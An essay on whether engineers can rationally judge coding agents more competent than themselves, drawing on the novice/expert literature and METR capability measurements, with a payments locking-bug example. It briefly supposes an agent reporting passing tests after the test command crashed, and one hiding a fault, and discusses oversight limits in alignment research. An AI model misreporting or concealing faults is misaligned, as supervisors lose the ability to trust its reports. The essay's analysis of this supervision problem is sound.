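# Can non-experts rationally evaluate coding agents more competent than themselves?

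## The problem of judging a more competent worker

The novice/expert problem is how someone who lacks knowledge in a field can tell who has it. Philosophers have mostly discussed it with doctors, scientists and courtroom witnesses in mind, but it now comes up daily in software engineering, where people decide whether to accept work from AI systems that can outperform them. In Plato's *Charmides* (170d–e), Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does, and whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Translators often render Plato's word for what the doctor has, *technē*, as "knowledge", though the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001) suggests in *Experts* that "expertise" may be closer. Someone without medical knowledge can't settle the matter by asking the claimant medical questions, because they can't tell whether the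 answers are right.

The philosopher John Hardwig stated the modern version most starkly in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) and "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991). A layperson usually lacks the premises from which an expert reasons, cannot tell how well those premises support the conclusion, and has never heard of most of the objections. Hardwig concluded that the layperson's reliance on the expert is therefore blind. (The 1991 paper starts with "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier.) He still thought laypeople could get knowledge from experts this way. Goldman objects that this concedes a good deal to the sceptic, because a person whose trust is blind seems to have no rational justification for it, even if they gain knowledge. He replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have their own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons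 are good. Those would rest on indirect evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable the source is. Goldman names five places to look for it, from the experts' arguments to their track records. Other philosophers hold that trust in what people say is reasonable by default.

In this literature, a novice is someone who cannot settle a question in a field from their own knowledge. The term is relative to the question, so a skilled engineer can be a novice about part of her own system. Goldman asks whether novices can make justified judgments about experts *while remaining novices*. The proviso matters because many novices could learn enough to judge for themselves. He assumes that time, cost or ability will stop them from doing so before they have to decide. For engineers, the obstacle is usually that learning enough would take away most of the benefit of delegating the job. For example, someone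 might need a few weeks to learn how databases handle simultaneous requests.

How well a novice can judge an expert depends heavily on which of the expert's statements the novice can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for someone who cannot find out its truth from personal knowledge, and exoteric for someone who can. Sometimes the obstacle is vocabulary, but often the novice understands every word and still cannot tell whether the statement is true. The same statement can also move from one category to the other. In Goldman's example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on the day can look up and check. Similarly, the owner of a broken air-conditioning system does not know what will fix it, but can tell after the repair whether the room is getting colder.

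### Coding agents in late 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished software work with a report. Its supervisor is the engineer who decides whether to rely on the agent or accept its work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how capable these agents are in units of human labour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a person with relevant expertise takes over it, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Then it fits a logistic curve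 to each agent's successes and failures. With $t$ for the human time, the curve has the form

$P(\text{success}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$

where $a$ reflects the agent's general ability and $b$ how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ that makes the exponent zero, which is $e^{a/b}$. It is a measure of difficulty. It does not give the time for which an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

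The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest on record, at about five hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. In that sense, an engineer may be supervising a model that is better at the job than she is.

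The trend is more certain than any single figure. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the twelve-hour estimate, because the older task suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor held for the November result, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, rather than 27. The time scale may also measure progress unevenly. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI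 time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

A more important limit for a supervisor is that most of the tasks behind METR's horizon are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score. METR warns that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knows the project could be much faster. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when graders score the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

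The November update added tasks that require judgment, and the models do worse on them. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. On the same tasks, however, newer models have gone in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so this gap may be closing too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

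The agent is probably better than its supervisor at writing a tricky algorithm to a clear specification, but she probably knows more about what the company promised its customers and why the old code looks so strange. So she is not a layperson judging an agent that is better at everything.

A worker can also be better than the supervisor without being good. Thomas Grundmann's later chapter, also called *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who surpasses most people in the field and is also competent enough by an absolute standard. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, but the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert at judging personality, however far he surpassed his neighbours in phrenology, because nobody can tell someone's personality from the shape of their skull. Grundmann does not require understanding. The mathematician Ramanujan grasped correct solutions to hard problems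 without having proofs of them, and other people did well to defer to him. If that is right, a supervisor needs to know how often a language model's code is sound, but she doesn't need to know whether the model understands it.

### A service that charges twice

Suppose a payments service sometimes charges customers twice. A customer presses "pay", the connection drops, and the app sends the request again. If both requests reach the servers at nearly the same moment, each server checks for an existing charge, finds none, and charges the card. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent rewrites the code that handles simultaneous retries so that each request must first lock the order, and only one request can hold the lock at a time. The agent reports that all tests pass. The engineer tries the new version on a small share of live traffic, and the double charges stop.

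The engineer cannot judge the locking scheme. The lock might expire after thirty seconds when the bank occasionally takes thirty-one to answer, which would let a second request in. A server might crash after charging the card but before recording the charge. Two requests might each hold a lock that the other needs, and wait forever. A specialist in concurrent systems would know which of these faults the scheme rules out. The engineer understands the terms and can follow the agent's account of why the scheme is safe, but she cannot tell whether the account is right. Any of these faults, if present, would be a silent defect, which is a fault in code that passes whatever checks people run on it.

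Goldman's distinction separates the claims in this story. "All tests pass" is exoteric for her, since she can run the tests again. "The double charges have stopped" was esoteric when the agent finished and became exoteric once real customers had used the new version. "No timing of retries can charge a customer twice" is esoteric. A single double charge would show that it is false, but a week without one shows very little, because the timing that causes it may come up only once in several months. The air-conditioning repair was easier to judge, since the room stays hot if the repair fails.

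### How the supervisor differs from the philosophers' novice

Goldman's novice has to decide which of two experts who contradict each other is more credible. The engineer has only one agent, so no opponent points out what it has missed. She also has to find out something different. The novice makes progress by learning that one expert deserves more trust than the other, even if neither deserves much. The engineer has no second agent for comparison, so she needs some idea of how reliable hers is in absolute terms, which is harder to get. On the other hand, Goldman notes that default trust cannot help a novice whose two experts disagree, since nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The engineer does not face this problem, because no second expert contradicts her agent's report.

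Grundmann separates cognitive experts, who competently produce judgments, from performative experts, who competently do things, as a carpenter or a chess player does. He and Goldman both concentrate on cognitive experts. A coding agent has to be assessed as both, because it delivers a report, which is a set of statements, and code, which anyone with the right machine can run. This is a real advantage over Socrates' patient, who could not test a diagnosis repeatedly before acting on it. But running the code helps more with some faults than with others. It shows what the code does under the conditions somebody thought to test, and the faults in the locking scheme appear under other conditions.

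Goldman contrasts the novice's problem with that of experts who appraise one another. He borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of direct calibration, in which a scientist grades a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with the scientist's own. The engineer is in both positions, because she knows part of the field. She can judge the agent's changes to the request handling and the error messages as she would judge a colleague's. If they are excellent, she may be tempted to assume the locking is too.

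With a human colleague, that inference is fairly good, because people who write careful code in one place tend to know their limits in another. It is less reliable for an agent. METR describes AI capabilities as uneven, or "jagged", relative to people's, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The unevenness may be mild within a single codebase, since locking is much closer to request handling than, say, law is to programming. Still, the engineer's grade is evidence about the parts she marked, and she needs a further premise to extend it to the part she could not mark.

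### What "evaluate" can mean

Evaluating a coding agent can mean choosing between agents, deciding how much to rely on one, or deciding whether to accept a particular change. Evidence that helps with one of these decisions can be nearly useless for another.

To choose which agent to pay for, a team only needs to know how the agents compare on work like its own. It can still choose wrongly if it looks at the wrong measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but in the hand-assigned grades Hong reported for real work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

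Deciding how far to rely on an agent means setting a policy on which jobs it may do, whether it may touch the live database, and who reads its changes before they reach customers. That policy should depend on the agent's success rate over a whole class of tasks and on how much harm its failures do. Even the best agent on the market might be too unreliable to work on payments without review.

A supervisor deciding whether to accept a particular change is judging a single case, and the agent's success rate is only a starting point. In METR's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near one half, but its chance of success on most individual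 tasks was much higher or lower. A supervisor who knows only the average cannot tell which kind of task she has in front of her. If she could, she would sometimes be right to accept a change from a mediocre agent, such as three lines she can read herself, and to reject one from the best agent.

### What would make the judgment rational

None of these decisions requires certainty. Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably accept a view outright, but also whether she can justifiably give one expert more credence than another. The supervisor's confidence can also come in degrees, and her judgment is rational when her confidence matches what her evidence supports. Being rational is different from being right. If the agent is good, an engineer who approves everything without looking will usually be right, but her trust is still blind in Hardwig's sense. An engineer who approves a change on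 strong evidence has made no mistake in reasoning if the change turns out to be faulty.

Evidence about a source can quickly change how confident we should be in what it reports. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. The engineer would similarly lose her reason to believe the agent's report if she discovered that the test command had crashed on starting and the agent had reported a pass anyway, even though she would have learned nothing new about locks.

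How much confidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that $p$ is her justified confidence that the change is sound, $L$ the loss if she accepts an unsound one, and $C$ the price of a further check that would catch the fault. Skipping the check makes sense only if

$(1 - p) \times L < C$

Suppose a faulty locking scheme would cost a non-expert's company $50,000 in refunds and lost customers, and an outside specialist would review it for $1,000. She should skip the review only if she is more than 98% confident that the scheme works. A clean trial and a full set of passing tests might make her 95% confident. Even if that is exactly the right level of confidence given her evidence, she should still pay for the review. For a change to the wording of receipts, where the worst outcome might cost $500, the same review would never be worth buying, so she can accept the change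 with very modest confidence.

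## The view that non-experts can use indirect evidence

Optimists about the novice/expert problem think that a novice can often find good reasons for trusting an expert without learning what the expert knows. The best-known version of this argument is Goldman's reply to Hardwig. Goldman uses $R$ for the expert's reasons for a conclusion and $R^*$ for the novice's reasons for thinking that $R$ is good. For example, a patient who can't read a scan may know that the radiologist has caught several tumours that other doctors missed. The radiologist wouldn't include that fact among the reasons for the diagnosis, but it gives the patient a reason to think that those reasons are good.

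Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror has no opinion of her own about who did it, but she can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. He then asks whether a novice can check people who claim specialist knowledge in a similar way.

His answer relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. If one expert in a debate has a reply to everything and the other does not, superior knowledge would explain the difference, so the novice infers that the first expert probably knows more. The novice then infers that this expert is more likely to be right about the question at issue. Either inference can fail, since the better debater may just have had good coaching, and a real expert can still be wrong about a particular question. A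 listener who could follow the arguments would need neither inference, because she could reason from the premises to the conclusion without considering the speakers' abilities.

The same reasoning applies to a history of successes. Goldman points out that many of the questions we ask experts have a huge number of possible answers. If only one of 10,000 medicines would cure a patient, a doctor who guessed would find it about once in 10,000 tries, so luck is very unlikely to explain why a doctor regularly finds the right one. Luck could much more easily explain three correct yes-or-no answers.

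Goldman's five places to look for $R^*$, which he does not present as a complete list, are:

- Arguments: how well the experts support their own views and criticise their rivals'.
- Agreement: how many other supposed experts take the same side.
- Appraisals by meta-experts, who are people qualified to judge who is an expert, including those who award credentials.
- Interests and biases: whether an expert has something to gain from a particular answer.
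- Track records: how often the experts have been right before.

### From a few verified experts to many

Agreement and appraisal both consist of other experts' opinions, so the novice needs a reason to trust those experts too. Goldman proposes starting with track records. Novices can sometimes check these for themselves, because an answer that only experts could judge at first can later be judged by novices, as when an eclipse arrives on the predicted day or a repaired machine runs again.

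Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, she can extend her trust to others. If the verified experts train people, the trainees probably have similar information and methods. The experts' recommendation of someone they never taught is also evidence, because people inside a field can assess each other's work in ways that outsiders can't. Suppose a company has learned over ten years that Maria's warnings about database failures come true. Her colleagues then have some reason to trust the two people she trained and the outside consultant she recommends.

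Goldman notes that some experts teach better than others, or set stricter standards before they certify anyone, so a novice should want to know about the training as well as the teacher. The novice should also trust a recommendation less as the chain leading to it gets longer. If a competent person's recommendation has a 90% chance of leading to another competent person, three recommendations in a row guarantee only about a 73% chance ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$) that the last person is competent.

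The starting point matters because a profession can keep awarding credentials without having much expertise. Certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental, and the certifiers may be wrong about those. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who in 1994 cast serious doubt on the expertise of credentialed mental health professionals.

Goldman's verdict is "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and most novices rarely know the records of the experts they face. He claims only that novices can verify records in some cases, which is enough to answer a sceptic who thinks they never can. He returned to the problem two decades later in *How Can You Spot the Experts?* (2021). As *The emergent basis of expert trust* notes, he accepts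 that his strategies need background information novices will not always have.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more confident. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she thinks citizens who cannot assess climate research can still vote responsibly on policies that depend on it, and she assumes only that they have a high-school education and access to the web. She says a citizen should judge each witness's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility" (readiness to answer evidence and objections from others), then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. The Reuters Institute (2026) includes her criteria in a paper for journalists.

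For expertise, Anderson offers a ranking with eight levels:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
3. Scientists with doctorates in other fields.
4. Scientists from other fields with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging how the field uses statistics.
5. Scientists with doctorates in the field itself.
6. Scientists who regularly publish research in the field.
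7. Scientists whose findings other experts recognise and build on.
8. Leaders of the field.

The weight a layperson should give someone's testimony rises with each level, especially steeply over the last three. Anderson thinks laypeople can place almost any witness on this list, because biographies and publication records are easy to find online.

The criteria for honesty and responsibility serve mostly to rule people out. Conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents count against a witness's honesty. As Grundmann points out, any of these signs is a reason not to follow a person, but their absence does not make the person an expert, since many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

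One mark of irresponsibility is what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist names six fossil animals that lead from a four-legged hoofed mammal towards modern whales. If the critic repeats that there are no such fossils, even a listener who has never heard of the animals can see that the critic hasn't answered. But if the critic replies, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply passes this test because it has the form of a rational response.

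Anderson applies her criteria to climate change. She limits her citizen to the first few results of a Google search and prominent links from them, and finds these sources sufficient. Wikipedia led to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, and none rejected it. It also led to a poll in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

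Climate change suits the method unusually well because thousands of scientists had worked on the question, other researchers had surveyed them, and volunteers had written up the results for the public. An engineer who wants to know about one locking scheme will find no comparable surveys or summaries. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, but that doesn't help an engineer much while customers are being charged twice.

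The method also needs a consensus of *experts*, so the citizen must already have some idea of who the experts are. Grundmann, who thinks laypeople can rarely use track records, starts from trust in science as an institution. When science works well, it admits only trained or talented people, makes them compete, rewards rigour and excludes no viewpoint. Membership is then evidence of at least minimal expertise, and agreement among members shows which view to follow. Laypeople should withdraw this trust if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics.

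### Novices who check themselves

Anderson distinguishes between being able to judge experts and being disposed to judge them well. The share of Americans who believed that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010, while scientists were becoming more certain of it. She partly blames misleading news reports and people's tendency to mix with those who agree with them. She also cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people gave equally clear credentials more weight when they liked the conclusion. Participants saw the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said the risk from warming was high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When authors with the same credentials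 said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

The philosopher Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 that Anderson's criteria are much harder for novices to use than we would hope. Novices who already hold a wrong opinion need the criteria most but are the least likely to apply them correctly, because they lack some of the necessary knowledge and tend to resist correction. Brennan therefore proposes that novices should also assess themselves as they assess experts. He calls the additional criteria, which concern the novice's own thinking, metacognitive reliability conditions. He describes his optimism about them as reserved.

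The engineer could start by asking whether she has a reason to want the fix to be sound, such as having promised it by Friday. She could then ask whether the same evidence would have convinced her if the agent had recommended two more weeks of work. She could also ask whether she knows enough to tell which of the agent's past successes are relevant to locking. She doesn't need to understand the scheme to answer these questions, but she might still answer them badly, because she is relying on the same judgment she is trying to check. She would probably do better if she wrote down in advance which results would make her call in a specialist.

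### The engineer's reasons

In the payments example, $R$ is the argument that the locking scheme is safe against expired locks, server crashes and requests stuck waiting for each other. The agent's report may include the whole argument, but the engineer can't judge it, so reading it does not give her $R$ in the relevant sense.

Her $R^*$ might include the agent's record over the past year, when it made 40 changes to code that handles simultaneous requests, 38 of which have caused no known trouble. A specialist with a good record reviewed six of the changes and approved of them. The agent also regularly reports its failed tests. None of this evidence is about the new locking scheme, but the best explanation for it may be that the agent is good at this kind of work, in which case the new scheme is probably sound. The engineer also has to consider other explanations. The earlier jobs may have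 been easier, or some of the 38 changes may contain defects that nobody has found yet.

Even at face value, 38 out of 40 is a success rate of 95%, which by itself falls short of the 98% confidence she would need before skipping the outside review. The clean trial on live traffic may raise her confidence further, but it is evidence about the code itself, so it isn't part of $R^*$. It will become part of the agent's track record when she decides about the next change.

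She can also use indirect evidence to choose the reviewer. Anderson's ranking has no obvious place for a coding agent, but it is easy to adapt to a human specialist. The engineer can look up whether the specialist has built payment systems or published on concurrency, and ask former clients how the specialist's work held up. So even if she can't find out how good the agent is, she may be able to identify someone who can judge its code.

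### What the strategy assumes about experts

Goldman and Anderson designed their methods for judging people. A surgeon's track record is useful because the same person will perform the next operation. A coding agent consists of a model plus the instructions and software around it, and its supplier can alter any of these without renaming the agent. The engineer's 40 earlier changes are therefore good evidence only if they came from an agent similar enough to the one she is using now.

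Extending trust to trainees also assumes that training passes on skill fairly predictably. A company that has built one good agent deserves some trust when it releases another, but a supervisor still needs to check whether the new agent has kept the particular skills she relies on. Agreement between experts is evidence only if they judge independently and could have disagreed. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether it was true or false. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake, whereas two human reviewers usually have different teachers and blind spots.

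Anderson's tests for honesty and responsibility rely on motives that laypeople can recognise, such as money, and on a community that holds its members to account. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) argues that AI systems used in education act as experts without the accountability that human experts face. The same worry applies to coding agents. A human contractor who hides a fault may lose clients and their reputation, but it isn't obvious what would discourage an agent from hiding one.

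The case for default trust may also be weaker for agents than for people. Goldman notes that the philosopher Richard Foley defends such trust partly on the grounds that other people are similar to oneself. An engineer is much more like her colleagues than like a language model.

The strategy also works only if expertise leaves signs that a novice can notice. The philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that a good informant must be competent and have some detectable mark of competence. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies this requirement to AI, and warns that a source that is reliable on average can still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. Human experts often hesitate or refer a problem to someone else when they reach those limits. A supervisor would need to know whether her agent does anything similar, and at the right times.

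Knowing what a tool can and cannot do may substitute for some of this biographical evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says that patients trust doctors because of their training, experience and knowledge, and that many people now give AI tools similar authority, including for programming. It suggests that a technology can deserve that authority for a task when people understand its abilities and limits well enough. For the locking scheme, people would need to know how often the agent gets concurrent code wrong, and on what kinds of problem.

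## The view that using this evidence already takes expertise

Pessimists reply to Goldman and Anderson that reading indirect evidence correctly often takes the expertise that novices lack. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) makes this case in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He agrees with the optimists that the criteria pick out reliable experts, that people use them all the time, and that people can gain knowledge this way. But he denies that the criteria can give novices independent grounds for their trust, which is what Goldman needed to answer Hardwig.

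### Extending trust and grounding it

Levy raises much the same objection to each of Goldman's criteria. A criterion is good evidence only if some further condition holds, and in a hard case the novice can't tell whether it does.

Agreement among experts, for example, counts as evidence only if they judge independently, but scientists have to depend on each other. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. How much of this is healthy varies between fields, and even within a field. So when a critic of climate science calls the consensus groupthink, a listener who wants to answer has to know how far climate scientists *ought* to rely on each other, and few people outside the field know that.

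Track records have a similar problem when experts dispute what happened, because a novice then can't tell whose predictions were right. Levy's example is the effect of the 2008 recession on death rates. One study estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, while other evidence suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession.

Levy concludes that the criteria only let us extend trust we already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a stranger with a degree from one of them, and someone who trusts other institutions will do the same with theirs. He points out that few Fox News viewers or *New York Times* readers investigate the experts they encounter. They notice a job title and an institution, and assume that the outlet has chosen well. People who end up wrong about the climate usually do so because they started from bad sources,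 not because they skipped a check that Anderson recommends. Checking more carefully by the standards of those sources wouldn't have helped. Levy would therefore rather make reliable sources easier to recognise than give novices more advice.

The engineer with the double-charging bug extends her trust in this way when she relies on the specialist who approved six of the agent's earlier changes. She trusts the specialist because former clients were satisfied, and she trusts the clients because they seem competent. An engineer at another company could follow the same steps and end up with a bad specialist. Levy would accept that the first engineer may gain knowledge from her specialist. But the first engineer couldn't cite her method as the reason her trust is better than the other engineer's.

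### Trespassing

Levy's second argument uses the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing. Experts trespass when they settle a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence themselves. For example, a virologist might announce that the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs, although much of that question belongs to economics. Philosophers generally treat trespassing as a defeater, meaning that learning a judgment was reached this way gives us a reason to doubt it.

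The argument then runs:

1. Experts who settle questions outside their own field are usually unreliable, despite their training.
2. A novice who picks a side in a lasting dispute between experts also settles questions outside her competence, such as whether a consensus is independent enough.
3. The novice is no better placed to do this than a trespassing expert.
4. So her choice is at least as unreliable, and knowing how she made it gives her a reason to doubt it.

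Levy argues that in hard cases a novice can't judge the experts without also judging questions in their subject. This answers the optimist, who will reject the second step because Goldman's novice was supposed to judge only the experts. Even recognising a trespasser, someone who speaks outside their own field, can take expertise. Brennan counts the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser and asks how a novice could know that. Levy thinks the case is harder than Brennan realises, because climate science needs physicists, so being a physicist doesn't show that Happer is outside his field.

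The third step is weaker when the person choosing knows part of the subject. Levy says in a footnote that deciding between existing answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, since one can build on whatever the experts agree about. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, go further and argue that trespassers can be justified by their relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have thought. They add that a justified trespasser must have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. An engineer who knows payments but not locking could meet this standard if she took very seriously what concurrency specialists regard as settled and as dangerous.

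Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield also object that Levy's wider theory, epistemic environmentalism, blurs the difference between responding rationally to evidence and belonging to a group that gets things right, and that it demands uncritical deference to apparent experts. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they badly mischaracterise his view. The objection matters for supervisors because an engineer whose company happens to have bought an excellent agent may accept good work without having any good reason to trust it.

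### Experts who want something

*Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (Guerrero, 2017) examines what Guerrero calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one person knows much more than the other, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the novice some reason for doubt. Lawyers, politicians and salespeople often speak in such contexts. Philosophers who defend default trust tend to think about strangers giving directions, who have no reason to lie, and Guerrero argues that their conclusions don't carry over to strategic contexts. Even if a salesperson happens to tell the truth, the customer could easily have met one who didn't, and wouldn't have noticed the difference. On a common view, people don't know something if they could so easily have been wrong about it, so the customer doesn't know that the salesperson's claim is true.

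Guerrero separates four questions that a novice may need to answer:

- Is this person an expert?
- Is she more of an expert than someone else?
- Does she believe what she is telling me?
- Is this particular statement likely to be true?

Credentials help with the first two but hardly at all with the third. Debating confidently doesn't reliably help with any of them. A coach can train a speaker to answer every objection promptly, and listeners who can't follow the content won't notice when an answer is empty. Guerrero rates records that novices can understand more highly, but he wants records of honesty as well as success, and nobody has compiled either for most experts. He proposes a public database, run by a neutral body, from which courts and journalists could also choose experts at random.

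A supervisor's choice between agents depends on the second question, and the decision to accept a change depends on the fourth. In one way, coding agents are closer than most human experts to having a database like Guerrero's, because METR and Epoch AI publish results for models that many companies use. But those results mostly concern success and provide much less evidence about honesty.

### Buying expertise

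John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued in "What Money Cannot Buy" that a company can't reliably buy expertise it can't recognise. He returned to the argument in "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth" (2020). Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely.

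Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applies the argument to people who hope that AI systems will work out how to make more powerful AI systems safe. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people delegate thinking that they couldn't do themselves. The client may misunderstand a good expert or hire a bad one. Worst of all, the client may never notice that something went wrong, and so can't learn from it and try again as people usually do. He thinks the same problem affects the training of AI models, because raters who can't tell expert reasoning from an imitation can't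 reliably reward expert reasoning.

Still, people who can't program buy working software every day. The cancer example is harder than it needs to be. Bezos would recognise a cure once patients recovered, but he has no affordable way to try thousands of candidates. An engineer can ask an agent for five versions of a web page in an afternoon and keep the one that works. Wentworth's argument is much stronger for the locking scheme, because five versions would all look equally good to the engineer.

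In a review published with the essay, the reviewer objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client can benefit from an expert who knows more. The reviewer adds that if this were mostly false, correct solutions would persuade people no more often than incorrect ones. Wentworth also accepts that partial knowledge helps, and he expects clients who understand somewhat more to do somewhat better, even if they are still far from being experts.

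### Obvious fields, subtle fields and islands

How much a buyer needs to know depends on how visible failure is in the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise success in it. For example, anyone can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Sometimes non-experts can only test the field as a whole. Passengers can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust the profession and the licences it awards.

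A field is subtle if it takes expertise to tell good results from bad ones. Nguyen's examples include number theory, where he can't tell a good proof from gibberish. But a subtle field may be linked to an obvious one, where non-experts can recognize success. Hardly anyone can evaluate particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. Kitcher calls this way of checking a field indirect calibration. Nguyen also points out, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, that if every field that draws on a theory starts failing its own tests, an outsider has a reason to doubt the theory.

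Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that is both subtle and unlinked. He thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. He calls near-islands "cognitive swamps". In these fields, tests exist but outsiders find them very hard to interpret. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been a swamp.

### Which parts of software are which

Non-experts can easily judge most of what they see on a web page. A customer can tell as well as an engineer whether the "pay" button works. But someone with good eyesight may not notice that a blind customer's screen reader can't read the form properly.

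A cryptographic routine is subtle, because badly encrypted data can look just as random as well-encrypted data and still turn back into the original for someone with the key. But cryptography has plenty of links. Researchers publish attacks on each other's methods, banks and web browsers depend on the methods that survive, and a serious failure can lead to widely reported thefts. The engineer therefore has good reason to trust a standard library that her agent uses unchanged, but much less reason to trust a routine the agent wrote itself, which nobody has tried to break.

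The locking scheme is subtle too, but it has a slow link to the company's accounts, where any double charge will eventually appear.

Nguyen recommends that experts in general rely on each other the way programmers rely on code they can't inspect. Programmers divide a program into modules that exchange only a few agreed inputs and outputs, so nobody has to understand how anyone else's module works inside. Similarly, he imagines a laboratory that tells doctors exactly how to collect a blood sample, then sends back one measurement and a list of things that might have gone wrong. The doctors can still make mistakes, but only at the two points where they deal with the laboratory.

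The engineer could ask the agent to list the conditions under which its locking scheme is safe. If one condition is that the bank always answers within thirty seconds, she can see the problem without understanding locks, because she knows that the bank sometimes takes thirty-one. This is a useful way to apply her own expertise, but it depends on the agent listing every condition, and timing faults are especially likely to cross the boundaries between modules.

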